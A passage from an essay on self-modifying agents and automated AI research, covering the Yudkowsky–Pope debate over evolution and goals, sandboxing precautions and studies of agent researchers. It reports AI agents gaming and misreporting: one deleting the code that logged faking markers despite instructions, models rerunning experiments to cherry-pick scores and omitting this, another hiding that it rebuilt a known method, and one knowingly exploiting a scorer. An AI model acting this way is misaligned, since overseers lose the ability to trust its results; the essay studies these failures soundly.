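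One agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two changes, by removing the code that recorded the markers. The model could still fake, but the scorer could no longer detect it. The agent did this even though it had instructions to leave the markers alone and the team had hidden the scoring code from it. Such exploits were more frequent when the team did not hide the scoring code.

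Even without an exploit, a score can measure something other than what its designers care about. The hyperagents that judged papers learned to predict which ones conferences had accepted. If the conferences' decisions were biased, a hyperagent would have to reproduce those biases to get a perfect score.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) uses human evolution to argue that the problem goes deeper than faulty tests. In his account, evolution selected our ancestors by one simple criterion, how successfully they passed on their genes. It produced people who want food, sex, friendship and many other things, but hardly anyone who wants to maximise the number of copies of their genes. These desires led our ancestors to reproduce well enough, but many people now use contraception to have sex without reproducing. Yudkowsky concludes that a system can do well on even an exact test throughout its training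 without acquiring the goal it measures, and may pursue something else once its circumstances change.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied in two essays in 2023 that training an AI differs crucially from evolution because it shapes behaviour directly. Natural selection shaped people's behaviour only indirectly, by selecting genes that set up a learning brain and a reward system for it to learn from. Each person then acquired values over a lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts the network that produces the behaviour, so Pope compares it to learning within a lifetime. People do tend to come to value what has rewarded them, as when someone learns to love ice cream by eating it. Developers can also watch what a model does and train it again, while evolution could not foresee contraception and correct for it.

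Pope's reply is persuasive about gradient descent but less reassuring about self-modifying agents. The search keeps an agent's code based only on its score, much as natural selection keeps genes. With Hyperagents, selection also favors procedures for writing future agents, whose behaviour nobody has yet tested. Pope's distinction between selecting a learning process and training behaviour directly would put this closer to evolution than ordinary training is.

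The experiments so far don't settle the argument, because they ran at most a few hundred rounds of selection around a language model that never changed. Any goals the model had came from its earlier training. The agent that removed the markers need not have had different goals from its designers, because selection would have kept that change whatever had prompted it. Yudkowsky worries about what a system would pursue in new circumstances, which can't be determined from a test score in familiar ones.

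Designers have one advantage over natural selection, because they can read the code. Zhang and colleagues found the missing markers by inspecting the changes. The diagnosis step had access to the hidden tests for the task it was examining, so the researchers also looked for agents that had memorised answers, and found none.

Both teams ran their agents in sandboxes, closed environments that limited their access to other systems, and set a time limit on each run. They recorded every change so that people could trace an agent's ancestry. Hyperagents kept the final test tasks out of the agents' reach. This stops an agent from copying the answers but, as the team points out, not from exploiting the practice scores.

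These precautions limit the damage a bad agent can do and help people find it afterwards. They depend on people keeping up with the changes, which was possible with 80 or 100 agents. *Hyperagents* warns that more capable systems could change faster than people can check them.

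## Automated AI research compared with human researchers

Self-modifying agents change the code around a language model, but people invented nearly all the methods that make the model itself capable. AI companies now want agents to invent such methods too. They call this recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems help build better successors.

An automated researcher is an agent that reads earlier work, proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment and decides what to try next. Like an evolutionary search, it can make many attempts in parallel and keep whatever does well in a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's researchers were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But the agent draws on the human research in its training data rather than varying its ideas at random,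 and it can work out why an experiment failed, as Turing's human experimenter could.

The agent needs this guidance because each test takes a lot of computing time. Thompson could test 250,000 circuits at five seconds each, but testing a new way to train a language model requires training one. If each run takes ten hours on one GPU, a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours allows 300 runs, slightly more than the number of strings Elsberry's weasel program scored in a single generation.

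### Rediscovering a human invention

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on. They had no internet access and had to do everything from thinking of the idea to analysing the results.

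Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from changes the task's rules didn't allow. The allowed changes alone achieved 15% at similar training times, and Sol seems to have found them by copying known methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Scores vary by chance between runs, so this raises the reported score even if the method is worthless. With normally distributed scores, the best of ten identical runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average. The models' working notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's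 left them out. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the experiment tested their ability to implement the idea more than their ability to invent it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but its write-up did not mention this. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several discouraging experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, which suggests that the agents had trouble both coming up with an idea and making it work.

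The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because it judges one attempt per model against SDPO, a human project that succeeded. Many human projects fail, so the 15% doesn't mean that Sol is 15% as good as a typical researcher. The result also covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### Questions without a score

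Epoch AI's agents had a number to improve. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead asked agents to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help and wrote a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both.

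The reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents soon dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When their own automated reviews identified many of the faults that the experts later raised, the agents mostly added caveats to what they had already written. Both runs ended with hours left and more than half of the language-model budget unspent.

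An evolutionary search that got stuck like this could build on a weaker candidate from its archive, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Kirgis and colleagues' agents discarded ideas after one poor early test, and they had no reliable score from which to tell that this was a mistake.

A reader of the essay pointed out that decisions such as when to stop exploring depend on both the model and the software around it, so better software might fix some of these failures. The study is also limited to two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers were already known sceptics of rapid self-improvement, though they recruited colleagues who disagreed with them. The team still disagrees about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become too attached to their early conclusions.

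### Problems with a quick, clear score

Agents do much better when they can measure success quickly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents try to fix ten known faults of language models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about half an hour on one GPU, and used the scores on standard tests to improve the method. The best results beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also held on a test the agents had not used and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

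Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help, although a good human starting point was valuable for the Lion optimizer and the hyperagents' mathematics grader. Perhaps the language model could already generate most of the ideas the researchers could suggest. The comparison also favours the agents, because eight hours is very little time for research. At half an hour per test, a person with one GPU could run at most sixteen tests in a row.

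Making software faster is another task with a clear score. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people had eight working hours to speed up a training script, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. Everyone had an AI assistant, so the result measures the improvement from one model to the other, not the total benefit of using AI.

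People need to check automated research even when it has a clear score. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable cut the record time for training a small image classifier from 1.98 seconds to 1.828, after two other models had failed to improve it. Fable also exploited flaws in the scorer, sometimes knowingly, so people had to regrade its work to find the real gain. They ran the program 200 times, which takes about six minutes at that speed. Running a ten-GPU-hour experiment that many times would use two-thirds of the budget each model had in Epoch AI's study.

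So far, the improvements that agents find this way tend to be narrower than the best human inventions. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares the two. An AI method called TTT-Discover made one of the calculations in AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, over 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who set the problem said its strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". Muon, a human-designed optimizer, came out of a contest to train a small language model quickly, where it cut training time by 21%. It was later used to train the far larger Kimi K2.

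### The laboratories' own evidence

AI companies can observe agents in everyday research, where most tasks are much smaller than inventing a training method. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents finished such tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
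|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the figures don't isolate improvements in ability. The success rate could rise because researchers learned what agents are good at and handed over more of those tasks, or fall because they came to trust the agents with harder ones.

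The researchers value the agents highly. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and said in a survey that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents. But people still provide most of the direction. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output.

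GPT-5.6 Sol has been better at carrying out research tasks than at inventing methods. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a rather vague instruction to train another model, Luna, for particular skills. Sol had to find suitable settings, choose the GPUs, start the training and check that it was running properly. OpenAI already had a procedure for this kind of training. When Epoch AI asked Sol to invent a better one, Sol largely failed.

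*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report Google DeepMind published in October, found no significant speed-up in the company's overall rate of progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment.

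The following month, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, appeared to contradict this when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) explains that AI was helping to design models, adjust their settings, generate training data and find bugs. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents also controlled part of the computing power used to develop Gemini. But Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process could run without people.

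Both statements can be true. Google released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon, and the October report could not have fully accounted for them. A company can also release models more often without the models' abilities growing faster. And if each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may be contributing a great deal just to keep progress steady.

A formula known as Amdahl's law, which Kirgis and colleagues also invoke, shows why large gains on some tasks may hardly affect the whole. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, then

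overall speed-up = 1/(1 − p + p/s)

Kirgis and colleagues are right that a few slow tasks can hold back everything else, but the effect depends on how much of the work those tasks make up. If writing code takes a fifth of the time needed to develop a model, AI that did it instantly would make development only 1.25 times as fast. A hundredfold speed-up of half the work makes the whole about twice as fast, and a hundredfold speed-up of 90% makes it about nine times as fast. Nobody has measured the slow tasks' share of the work well, but Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* makes a start by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating how far current systems can automate each.

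### Proofs and experiments

AI systems already achieve far more in mathematics than most human researchers. OpenAI, for example, has announced new results on long-standing open problems, including some in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem needs).

Mathematicians and AI systems can write proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument. A person has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. After that, an author gains nothing by overstating the result or trying again hoping for a lucky score, because a proof with a gap fails every time. Proof checking also takes very little computing power compared with training a language model.

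AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence for blind trial and error, though. A checker gives no credit for a proof that is nearly right, so a search using random changes would face the same problem as the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU. A mathematician or a language model can instead reason about the problem and divide it into smaller statements to prove separately.

No software can check an experiment on a training method the way Lean checks a proof. The results are noisy, the experiment is expensive to repeat, and a method that works on one model may fail on another. Experts may not agree on what counts as a good answer to an open-ended question. Reading the finished paper is not enough to judge the work, because the paper may omit runs that its author discarded. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a study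 of 135 papers written by nine AI agents. Only three agents produced any paper that passed an integrity review, and no paper met all the criteria that scientists had set.

This again requires human time, which evolutionary search was supposed to save. Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours studying the records of two runs. At fifty hours per run, a person working 2,000 hours a year could examine 40 runs. Ordinary checking would be quicker, but agents can produce papers much faster than people can check them in similar depth. More agents would not help unless people could trust them to check one another.

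The alternative is to focus on problems with quick and reliable scores, as with AlphaEvolve, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Kirgis and colleagues expect this to bring rapid gains in efficiency but not a broad acceleration of AI research. Chen and colleagues' results are a reason to be less sure that the acceleration will stay narrow, because reducing deception in a language model also seemed like an open-ended problem until people wrote tests for it. Someone still had to decide what those tests should measure, and an agent that scores well may have missed whatever the tests left out.
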